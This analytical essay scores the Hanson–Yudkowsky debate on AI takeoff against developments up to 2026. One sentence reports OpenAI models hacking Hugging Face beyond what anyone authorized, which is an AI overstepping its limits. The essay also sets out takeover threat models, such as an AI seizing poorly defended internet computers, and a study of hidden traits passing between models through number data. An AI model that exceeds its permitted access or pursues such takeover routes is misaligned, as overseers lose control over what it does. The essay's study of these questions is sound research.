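A reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, another of Hanson's blog posts, complained that "within a century or so" isn't much of a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, most people who had read the forecast would be dead. The 2023 wording is even harder to check. If the transition were equally likely to begin at any time in the next three centuries, the chance of it beginning in any particular six years would be 2%. The lack of a takeoff since 2020 is therefore almost no evidence against the forecast, and a takeoff tomorrow would be only modest evidence for the 2023 version over a rival that also expects one. The forecast of a third jump is "not yet testable", mostly because too little time has passed.

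Hanson's claim about the speed of the transition will be easier to judge once the transition begins. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth. In 2023 he allowed about a decade for the whole transition. If world growth rose to 8% a year and stayed there for twenty years, both forecasts would be wrong, even though that would be an extraordinary boom.

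The claim that automated factories could double the economy in months could be tested without observing the whole economy. Researchers could measure how long one group of factories takes to double, if that group makes its own machines and most of its own materials with almost no human labor. No such group exists, so the claim is also "not yet testable".

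## The 2008 debate over where machine capability comes from

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether an economy that doubles every month would be more likely to enrich thousands of firms or only one. They debated this in a long exchange of posts in late 2008 on the blog they then shared, and again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and several later essays.

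Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to transform the world and thought growth could become extremely fast. Yudkowsky expected a local intelligence explosion, which he called "foom". One AI would rewrite its own design until, within weeks or hours, it was far smarter than anything else on Earth. Hanson expected a distributed takeoff, in which many competing projects and firms that trade with one another would share in very fast growth. He told the Jane Street audience that growth might well be quick and that "the issue is, how local will it be?"

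### What hung on the answer

Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated it, along with hypertext and video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

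Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools lacked the essential step, because they left their users' brains as they were. An advanced AI asked for a better method of storing memories could replace its own method with the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, and expected the process either to fizzle out or to run away. Hanson replied that economies already contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, usually producing steady exponential growth.

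The source of ability mattered because it affected how easily a small team could overtake everyone else. Suppose a team does 1% of the world's AI research, and each major insight doubles its output from the same people and machines. After seven insights its output has grown 128-fold and exceeds that of the other 99% combined, provided rivals haven't found or copied any of the insights. If ability depends mostly on hardware, a team with 1% of the world's chips has to buy, build or steal more, which takes time and attracts attention. If it depends mostly on accumulated knowledge, the team has to acquire what everyone else already knows before it can outdo them.

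Hanson estimated that an unimportant AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude before it could take over the world, and he found it incredible that this could happen in about a week. Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant that. He imagined some years of ordinary development up to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI had mastered nanotechnology, and he thought his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it.

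Hanson granted one exception, involving ems. An emulation is useless until it is correct, at which point it is as good as a person. If scientists learned to model brain cells only after computers had become cheap, the first team to succeed could run a great many ems at once. He thought this order of events relatively unlikely.

The Jane Street audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate. Afterward it favored Hanson by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided. Hanson wrote that contrarians usually "win" such events.

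### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

The clearest prediction in the debate, which Hanson made about Cyc, was wrong. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984. His staff wrote common-sense facts into a database in a logical notation so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Lenat had concluded from his earlier work on Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He therefore wanted people to write in knowledge until the system knew enough to read and learn on its own.

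Hanson found this reasonable. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He wrote that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects ought to import Cyc's database. A commenter quoted Hanson's stronger claim, that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing, and did not take it for granted.

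Yudkowsky called Cyc "unreservedly hopeless" and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random made-up symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but that the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson replied that the same test would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

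Hanson's claim about Cyc was wrong. Language models learned from ordinary human writing, and their developers didn't need Cyc's database. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format".

Yudkowsky's test is less decisive than it looked. Before training a language model, developers turn each piece of text into an arbitrary number, so the model never receives English names. If someone consistently swapped every word in the training text for an invented one, the model should learn nearly as much. It learns about Paris largely from the symbols that appear around the symbol for Paris. Cyc's symbols were also defined mainly by their links to other symbols, but it had only millions of hand-written links and no comparable way to learn from text, while a language model draws on a large part of everything people have published. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would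 fail, but the success of language models suggests that he was too quick to dismiss symbols linked only to other symbols as a source of knowledge.

### How much hardware a mind needs

In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky suspected that the roboticist Hans Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed to match the brain. Moravec had forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would do so by 2008. Yudkowsky thought a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He reasoned that evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and that neurons are extremely slow. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

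A 1996 desktop managed a few hundred million calculations a second at best. In the same year as Yudkowsky's comment, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that even the simplest useful emulation would need 10^18 calculations a second, billions of times more. The two figures are compatible, because copying a brain cell by cell may be a very wasteful way to get its abilities. But critics have attacked Yudkowsky's premise that the brain is badly designed. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a later forum essay, argued that brains are slow but get a great deal out of each operation, so an artificial mind on comparable hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain at the same clock speed. It also included the obvious reply that an AI's owner can add more hardware.

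Yudkowsky did give hardware a role. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving too slowly to matter until it took over poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but each later improvement would then run on the larger system. Still, he wrote in his 2013 essay that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware".

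Hanson thought AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the boom in neural networks in 2012, fits that description. Its developers wrote their program for graphics chips, which let them train a much larger version of a known type of network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020, the computing used in notable training runs doubled roughly every six months, an increase of about 65,000-fold.

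Algorithms improved quickly too. In their study of AI prices, Gundlach and colleagues credited better algorithms with cutting the cost of running a model of given ability about threefold a year. If training has become more efficient at a similar rate, hardware and algorithms together multiply the effective size of a training run by 4 × 3 = 12 each year, with hardware accounting for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 4 divided by log 12). This split is very rough because the two figures cover different years and activities, but it suggests that neither factor is negligible. Researchers also find better algorithms by running experiments, which takes a lot of computing.

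Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would be mostly about algorithms was wrong, and Hanson's claim about hardware and old methods held up. But Hanson went too far in giving new designs "only small credit" for AI's successes, because transformers improved speech recognition and image analysis as well as language models.

The claim that a 1996 desktop could run a human-level mind is "not yet testable", because it is about what a perfect designer could do, and nobody knows how small a mind can be. Yudkowsky has since attributed AI's heavy use of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right, but it is hard to see what in the history of AI could count against that explanation.

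He was partly right on one point. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, and useful models with several billion weights now run on a laptop. But a laptop couldn't have trained such a model, and the model learns nothing lasting as it runs.

### How many insights it takes

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that human-level AI was "probably about ten more insights" away. He meant ideas on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes, and he ruled out a number as low as one or as high as a thousand. When Hanson said that a machine in a basement would need a great many such ideas to beat the rest of the world, Yudkowsky replied that one or two might be enough.

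His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their lines split about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complicated new machinery in the brain, and the two brains have almost the same areas. Yet only humans have science and take part in the economy. Even chimpanzees that researchers raised among people had not become scientists. He concluded that a few changes to a mind's design can make an enormous difference.

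Hanson thought the change that mattered was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated over generations, though culture gives little benefit until there is enough of it. He thought chimpanzees do badly in human society largely because they, like most animals, won't take orders. He granted that something had happened to human brains, but asked how many more such changes might remain. He argued that a foom would need several, or one extraordinarily powerful one.

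Robin Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York has plenty of design faults, but a better-planned city in the desert would not attract many New Yorkers, because a city's value lies in the people already there and the many specific things they do. He expected a mind's "content", the mass of particular knowledge and skills in it, to matter much more than its "architecture", or overall design.

Language models make the distinction hard to apply. The basic design fits in a fairly short program, which looks like Yudkowsky's powerful insight. But the program can do nothing until training has set billions of weights, which look like Hanson's content. Much of the improvement from one generation to the next came from running similar programs at a larger scale, with many adjustments. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Others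 attribute the same progress to one or two simple ideas and far more computing.

In a later research proposal to Open Philanthropy, Hanson named three ways AI might first reach human level: emulation, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. Language models don't fit any of them well. A single general method now does work that once took many separate tools, but the breakthrough didn't give any one team a lead that others couldn't close.

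The forecast of about ten insights is "not yet testable" because no software does most human work yet and the two men never agreed on what counts as one insight.

Yudkowsky has the better record on whether one design could learn many skills. In the live debate, he pointed to his own head and spoke of "this algorithm". Hanson replied that there were millions of algorithms in there, and that laptops were slowly acquiring more of them. Yudkowsky saw a handful of major systems working together, and doubted that AI could replace a person in a job like biological research without being able to learn many other jobs. Training on text has since given one kind of network skills in programming, translation and mathematics that nobody programmed separately. But agents' skills remain uneven, and narrow programs have gone further in biology than he suggested. He imagined a general AI working out how proteins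 fold on its way to taking over the world. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which can do almost nothing else, largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020.

### What people already know

Hanson thought humanity's accumulated knowledge would be a barrier for any newcomer. He said that ordinary people would still outcompete a group with better-designed brains who had been left isolated in a forest. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was "about being able to learn lots of things, not about knowing lots of things". He expected an AI to read the internet and very quickly absorb whatever it found useful, though people sometimes remember him as expecting it to do without human knowledge altogether. He did think a well-designed mind would need less data than a person.

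The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky came from the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after a few days of practice against itself, played far better than any human. Yudkowsky pointed out that it played better without the strategy humans had accumulated over centuries. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

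Go suits self-teaching unusually well because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules determine exactly who won. DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, began by imitating human games. OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, another complicated game, learned by playing itself, but its developers designed its rewards by hand and scripted some of its choices.

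Language models fit Hanson's view much better. They get their general ability from human writing, and developers carefully choose its mixture of code, languages and scientific papers. In its 2023 report on the PaLM 2 model, Google credited more people with work on the data than on the model's design.

With newer reasoning models, developers are testing how much they can do without human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length by trial and error. The model wrote many solutions to problems with known answers, a program checked the results, and training made the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. This training used no worked examples of good reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, and both methods work best when practice is easy to repeat and a program can check the result. Mathematics and programming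 meet those conditions, and they are also where models have moved furthest beyond imitating people. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text, without which it would not have understood the problems.

Hanson's claim that machines would depend on accumulated human knowledge has therefore held for general-purpose AI. But he wrongly expected people to write that knowledge in by hand. Machines learned it by reading, much as Yudkowsky had imagined. The stronger idea that a general AI could work out for itself most of what people know is "not yet testable", since no one has built a comparably general system without human text.

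### Later scores

In 2023 one reader scored the predictions in the 700-page book, judging only questions on which the following fifteen years had provided strong evidence. Most were claims that the debaters had repeated. For each one, the reader asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky's position | Hanson's position | Who did better, according to the reviewer |
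|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first? | Other AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI projects share what their systems have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Can they share better algorithms? | Only with great difficulty | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on much more computing? | No | Largely | Hanson |
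| How much does stored human knowledge matter? | Little | A great deal | Unclear |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Yes | No, it takes many small ones | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded from a small sample that Hanson had done a little better, but that someone who gave Cyc great weight might call it a draw.

That result is fragile. The five clear calls split three to two, and two of Hanson's three wins concern sharing between projects, which is arguably a single question. Some readers also disputed a win, and one of them credited Yudkowsky on the sharing of learned content because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. The same reader credited Hanson on the importance of human knowledge, which the reviewer had left open. This reader thought only two broad results were unambiguous: Yudkowsky had been right that AI would come soon and use very general designs, and Hanson had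 been right about computing, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Those two judgments fit the evidence on hardware and Cyc best.

Yudkowsky has claimed a much larger win. He said that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", because systems like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued. He remembered telling Hanson that people design cars without having a special brain area for it, but the reviewer searched the book and couldn't find that argument. The transcript supports the claim that Hanson expected many separate algorithms. It gives less support to the idea that Yudkowsky predicted simple designs, since a system built on a few deep insights can still be complicated.

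An online exchange about Yudkowsky's record, shortly before the review, concerned the same point. A defender who had followed his work since about 2003 wrote that modern AI consists of simple, general programs that take over whole fields with the help of vastly more computing, and that this was, in short, what Yudkowsky had expected. But Yudkowsky's own words in the 2008 debate contradict the part about computing. His critic agreed that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and had put too much faith in many separate modules. But the critic argued that Hanson had come closer on computing and data, and that a small team with the computers of the mid-2000s could hardly have built an AI that took over the world.

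The defender also gave Yudkowsky credit because many researchers now take the danger of AI as seriously as he did when almost nobody else would. The critic compared him to someone who puts the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50%, and then sees everyone else raise their much lower estimates somewhat after an invasion. That person noticed a real danger early but may still have been badly overconfident. Foreseeing the direction of a change deserves separate credit from getting the number right, and neither man attached many numbers to his claims in this debate.

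## Whether gains in AI stay in one project or spread

A small team can overtake everyone else only if others don't get its improvements. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard those improvements would be to copy, and each described a mechanism specific enough to compare with what developers have done since.

### Two forecasts about sharing

In early December 2008, Yudkowsky argued in a post that gains would stay local, and Hanson answered it three days later. Yudkowsky wrote that almost every project hoping to build a general AI had its own design, and that nobody writing a new program bought ready-made concepts or skills for it. Programmers found it easier to collect raw data and let the program learn for itself, and cheaper computing would make that easier still. Two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build other ideas on top, so they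 would in effect think in different languages. Even AIs running the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned.

He expected better methods to face a similar barrier. An AI that rewrites part of its own program can use the change at once, but the change won't fit a program with a different design. Each improvement, and any further improvements it made possible, would therefore stay in the system that found it. He made an exception for AIs in the same "code-clade", a family of AIs with a common design that were built to trade.

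Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in many styles, as when some early cars ran on steam, and then converge. People gradually learn what works better, and popularity gives a design a further advantage. He wrote that visionaries take incompatible approaches, while companies that sell software try hard to match standards. Once AI projects had similar designs, they could share improvements, and loners who started from scratch would rarely beat them. A day earlier, he had noted that leaks and common standards reduce inequality even between projects that aren't trying to cooperate, and that rival projects can buy shares in each other.

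Hanson's forecast of standardization has held, for the reason he gave. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and so much software and hardware now suits transformers that developers of other designs start at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky's forecast that better methods would stay inside one system has failed, at least while people do most of the developing. One of his main reasons for it was the variety of AI designs, though he also considered what would follow if that variety disappeared.

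Gains shared among AI projects might not help anyone else. Yudkowsky compared humans in such an economy to a country that can't adopt new technologies. He thought uploads would be nearly as badly off, because a brain is undocumented and not designed for upgrades. Hanson's own premise that nobody can redesign an em supports this view. A distributed takeoff among AI companies could therefore leave ems behind, though this is "not yet testable" without ems.

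### How knowledge passes between models

Developers now have several ways to give one model what another has gained.

| Route | What passes | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | A better design or way of training | Chips, data and skilled people |
| Releasing weights | Everything the model learned | Chips to run it |
| Connecting two networks | One network's processed input, such as its encoding of a picture | Both sets of weights and a small trained connector |
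| Averaging weights | A blend of two models' skills | Two models trained from the same starting weights |
| Training on outputs | Whatever the outputs display | Access to the other model |

Developers can connect networks that were trained separately on different data, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that each AI system represents information in a form other systems can't use. A developer can freeze the weights of a network trained to recognize pictures, then use little compute to train a small extra layer that converts its activations into ones a language model can use.

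Averaging works only within a family. The developer fine-tunes two copies of one model on different tasks and sets every weight in a new model to the average of the two:

w = (w₁ + w₂) / 2

Because both copies started from the same weights, each weight still plays roughly the same part in both. This isn't true of networks trained separately. One might have a neuron for horizontal lines followed by a neuron for curves, while another has the same two in reverse order. Both recognize shapes equally well, but averaging their weights produces neurons that each respond half to lines and half to curves. Yudkowsky's code-clade describes this limit fairly well, although trading within a clade takes much less work than he expected.

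Nobody has a routine way to find facts stored in only one of two separately trained models and copy them directly into the other's weights. Developers mostly train each new generation from scratch, as Yudkowsky's account implies. But the models have human language in common, so text written by one can be given to another as input or used to train it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and fine-tunes a weaker model on them. The two models need not have the same design. Hobbyists did this early on, using GPT-4's answers to improve small versions of Meta's Llama.

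Hanson expected AI projects to trade learned content because they would adopt standard formats for it. Content does move between projects, but mostly as ordinary text or complete sets of weights, so his prediction held, but not for the reason he gave.

### Traits that passed through numbers

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues seems to support both men. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment and examines how robust its results are.

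Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes answered cats. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

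The instruction about cats slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce. A student with the same underlying weights can match those tendencies by shifting toward the state that produced them, and in doing so it also picks up the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, the same digits have no connection with cats.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that the trait spread only between models with the same starting weights, even though any model could read the data. Hanson's side can answer that it spread among those models without anyone designing a way to share it, and that many models have the same starting weights when many companies build on the same few open models. But sharing starting weights is a much stricter condition than sharing a design, which is what Hanson forecast. Two companies that each train a transformer from scratch use a common design but end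 up with models that don't share starting weights.

The effect is also a poor channel for anything useful. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common way to fine-tune by training a small add-on. It changes a block of original weights W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are narrow matrices. Their width r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its size. The researchers varied the rank and the opening instruction that every conversation starts with, then counted how often the student named the target animal. For wolves, one of Alibaba's Qwen models did so 8.9% of the time before training. With its standard opening instruction in both training and testing, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. Without that instruction in the test, the rank-32 student managed 12.9%.

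In another run, the instruction introduced the model as ChatGPT, and the student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that instruction and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's own. A preference for eagles transferred best at rank 64 and one for cats at rank 8, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1. Because the preference depends on so many details, it is weak evidence for either side about whether rivals can copy skills.

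### How far behind the followers are

The simplest measure of how quickly gains spread is the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI estimated at four months in May 2026. Scores also show a gap. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports that, by the Chinese company's account, its new open model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with two other open models less than three points behind. The best closed models scored 53 early that month.

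The lead among closed models doesn't stay with one company for long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed it in September. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the Intelligence Index on September 7, but by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58 (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, Artificial Analysis, September 2026).

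Rankings like these compare only models outsiders can test, so a company's private lead may be longer than its public one. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released.

Companies have also become more secretive about their methods. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It also doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues experimented on open models. This kind of secrecy delays competitors by months. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without explaining the training, and DeepSeek published a working method for training a comparable model the following January.

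Hanson wrote in a 2014 Overcoming Bias post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that a project may stop others from building on its gains by isolating itself, but it gives up the revenue that would help it grow. AI companies try to avoid this choice by selling a model's answers while hiding how they made the model. That works only partly, because customers can train other models on the answers and employees take methods with them when they change jobs.

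But the leader's advantage in ability can grow even if followers stay the same number of months behind. Suppose AI made research at every company ten times faster and the followers stayed four months behind. The leader would then be ahead by forty months of progress at the old pace. Claude Mythos Preview came only three years after GPT-4, and its time horizon was more than two hundred times as long. If progress sped up tenfold, gains that seem to spread fast today could spread far too slowly to keep followers close to the leader.

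### When AI works on AI

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or run away, which implies a sharp threshold. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or grows depending on k, the number of new reactions that each reaction sets off.

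Applied to research, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, one improvement eventually leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If each improvement in AI leads to k further improvements on average, one initial improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − k), which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, so a small increase in k can turn a boom that ends into one that doesn't end by itself. Yudkowsky noted that neutron output in plutonium can double in a tenth of a second with k at 1.0006.

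Even feedback above the threshold would not necessarily put one project ahead. In the 2014 post, Hanson pointed out that if better software helps people make better software nearly as much outside a project as inside it, the project gains little on everyone else. J. Storrs Hall, who had argued against a self-improving super-AI in an earlier book, described a different loop, one that runs through the whole industry, in a comment on *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016). Once AI visibly works, he wrote, money and talent pour in, results come faster and attract still more money, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris. His description fits the recent rise in investment fairly well.

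Several organizations now use AI to improve AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that, by the company's own measurements, it has an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. A Chinese institute in Shenzhen has helped spread tools for this work by releasing AscendGYM, a set of tests that makes it easier to use AI to write kernels for Huawei's processors. Kernels are the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, expects AscendGYM to help China pursue its own form of self-improvement.

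Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain, but it has probably risen.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the remaining 74%, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The estimate is crude because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. But it fits Anthropic's finding that its pace has not doubled in any sustained way. Cunningham and colleagues, writing as economists, also estimate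 that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to cause runaway progress.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned in September 2026 about AI that speeds up its own development. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, from the same month, describes a paper by more than twenty researchers whose tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The law might matter here because Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could repair only faults for which someone had written a test.

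### Hanson's conditions for a one-project explosion

In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson describes how a foom would have to work. A big innovation in AI design would quickly lead one small team to several related ones, making its AI better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing. He said the scenario looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot" and listed fifteen arguments against it, including that a few geniuses don't account for most research progress and that intelligence isn't vastly more useful in research than in other work. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that such brisk assertions were often much stronger than the sources behind them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

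In 2023 Hanson set out on Overcoming Bias what the scenario requires. His list is short enough to check.

Hanson usually discusses the possibility of one extremely potent innovation under the name "lumpiness", and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he treats it as the central question. If human-level AI arrived in one lump, at an unknown time averaging some two centuries away, the chance of it arriving next year would be about half a percent, which he thought high enough to justify acting early. If it arrived through thousands of small steps, people could see how far they had come. He cited the speed of the best locomotives since the nineteenth century, where the largest jumps were a small part of the total gain, and citation counts for research papers, which follow the same uneven but not extreme pattern in every field.

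The transformer paper is one of the most cited of this century, so by citations it was a large single advance, though citations measure attention better than ability. But the paper made the method public, and the gains came over years of scaling. A commenter on the 2014 post objected that a new way of organizing existing things can change the world quickly, as when Malcom McLean made the container the unit of shipping. That example shows how much one idea can be worth, but other shippers could see containers and buy their own. So far, no single innovation has given an AI company an advantage as large as the scenario requires.

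*Rivals can't use the method during the explosion.* The record suggests that a company can keep a method secret for some months, which would be long enough if the explosion took weeks but not if it took years. The two sides disagree about how fast it would be.

*Great ability in nearly all important areas.* Models have become far broader than Hanson expected, but they don't meet this condition because they still do little physical work and are uneven at desk work.

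Nobody knows how well a very large population of AI agents would organize itself. Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents at once, but people and ordinary software divide up the work, and the company screens every action.

The condition that AI be a full agent with its own plans and goals looked more demanding in 2023, when the best-known models answered one message at a time. It is now partly met. Companies have since built agents because customers want tasks finished. Most of these agents pursue aims that someone else gave them, though the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face went well beyond what anyone had authorized.

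Hanson also wrote that a language model would have to be very good at designing and testing new AI systems to start a foom, and that even then a foom would not be guaranteed. Judging by Anthropic's index, this is the condition changing fastest.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply, rejects most of these conditions. It argues that a superintelligent AI could build its own economy whatever rivals did, would find coordinating itself easy, and would need only a small modification to become an agent if it weren't one already. A response beneath it, apparently from Hanson, objects that a superintelligence exists only after the explosion and so can't explain how the explosion started. The objection is right about the order of events, because the conditions have to hold while the system is still ordinary, and the reply doesn't show that they would. But the reply was nearly right about agency,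 since turning a language model into an agent took little more than a loop and some tools.

### What the absence of a foom can show

There has been no foom in the eighteen years since the debate, but Yudkowsky did not claim to know which decade it would come in. Someone who expected foom and spread its date evenly over the fifty years from 2008 would have given a 64% chance of seeing none by now, while a skeptic would have given nearly 100%. A reader who began with even odds between the two views should now give the foom view about 39%, which is a real change but doesn't settle the question.

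Even that conclusion may be too strong, because Yudkowsky's explosion starts only after an AI becomes good enough at improving AI, and both forecasts allow ordinary progress before then. Similarly, years of safely running a reactor with k, the neutron multiplication factor, below 1 give no assurance about what happens above 1. Hanson's claim that no single project will overtake the rest is therefore "not yet testable", because the feedback from AI improving AI is still weak.

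The route AI has taken so far counts a little against Yudkowsky by his own standard. One of the paths to powerful AI that he said his theory allowed was a mind built with only partial insight and already using huge amounts of hardware. It would do many tasks well but be unable to redesign itself, so researchers would push it smoothly toward average human ability. He called this path unlikely and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". It describes language models up to about 2025 well.

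He also said his theory would be wrong if researchers pushed such a system somewhat past the level of a very smart human and it kept improving smoothly without ever gaining insight into its own workings. Hanson's argument would be in doubt if the leading company's lead over its rivals began to grow as its AI took over its research, and if the rivals could not close the gap with published methods and AI researchers of their own.

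## Changing one technology and holding social science fixed

Hanson wrote *The Age of Em* partly to show that people can study the future. In a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib, he asks why there are far more historians than futurists, and notes that many people answer that nobody can know the future. He told Horgan that anyone can study it by "consistently applying standard theories" to a new technology. If he is right, someone could apply the same theories to AI agents.

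### One assumption and many textbooks

Hanson starts with one disruptive technology, defines a scenario by a short list of assumptions about it, leaves other technology roughly as it is, and asks how each part of society would respond. He applies findings that most specialists accept and avoids theories that have never predicted anything. He told Fitch that he uses only the most basic results of each field, but draws on far more fields than academics usually combine. He compared the work to economic history, where scholars also use theory to fill the gaps between documents, though a futurist has fewer documents.

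Society is supposed to change a great deal in such a scenario. Hanson complained to the podcast host and investor Jim Rutt that the television series *Black Mirror* gives ems one small job, such as keeping a singer's fans company, while everything else stays familiar. He said that ems cheap enough for that would be cheap enough to take over nearly all work.

Hanson also simplifies the analysis by assuming supply and demand with little regulation, a new era that has already settled down, and minds that engineers can barely alter. He calls this looking for the keys under the lamppost, because a theorist can reach definite results about the simplest version of a scenario, even if a messier version is more likely. When nobody fully understands why a practice exists, Hanson assumes it will continue. Researchers haven't settled why people swear, for example, so he thinks ems will probably swear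 too.

Hanson defends writing a whole book about a scenario that may never happen by noting that few such books exist. He told Horgan that if the future deserves a hundred books, every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one, and that betting markets could estimate the chances.

Hanson's predictions about ems rely mostly on competition. In an interview with Wright, *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, he gave a rule for using it. Predicting what rich creatures will do requires knowing what they want, but for poor creatures you mostly need to know what it takes to survive. Ems would be poor, so he thinks he can say more about them than about people fifty years from now, who will probably still be rich.

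### Why an em would run a thousand times faster than a person

Hanson's estimate of how fast ems typically run illustrates the whole procedure. He starts from the engineering premise that the brain does many things in parallel, so adding processors should speed up an em. A minute of the em's experience should then cost about the same at any speed from a billion times slower than human to a million times faster. Cost therefore doesn't determine the typical speed, so he looks for another factor that does.

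Because training is expensive and workers have to retrain when their industry changes, Hanson expects ems to fit a whole career into the time the economy takes to double. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience 83 years in one calendar month, about as long as he thinks a mind stays competitive. A much slower em would have to retrain several times during its career.

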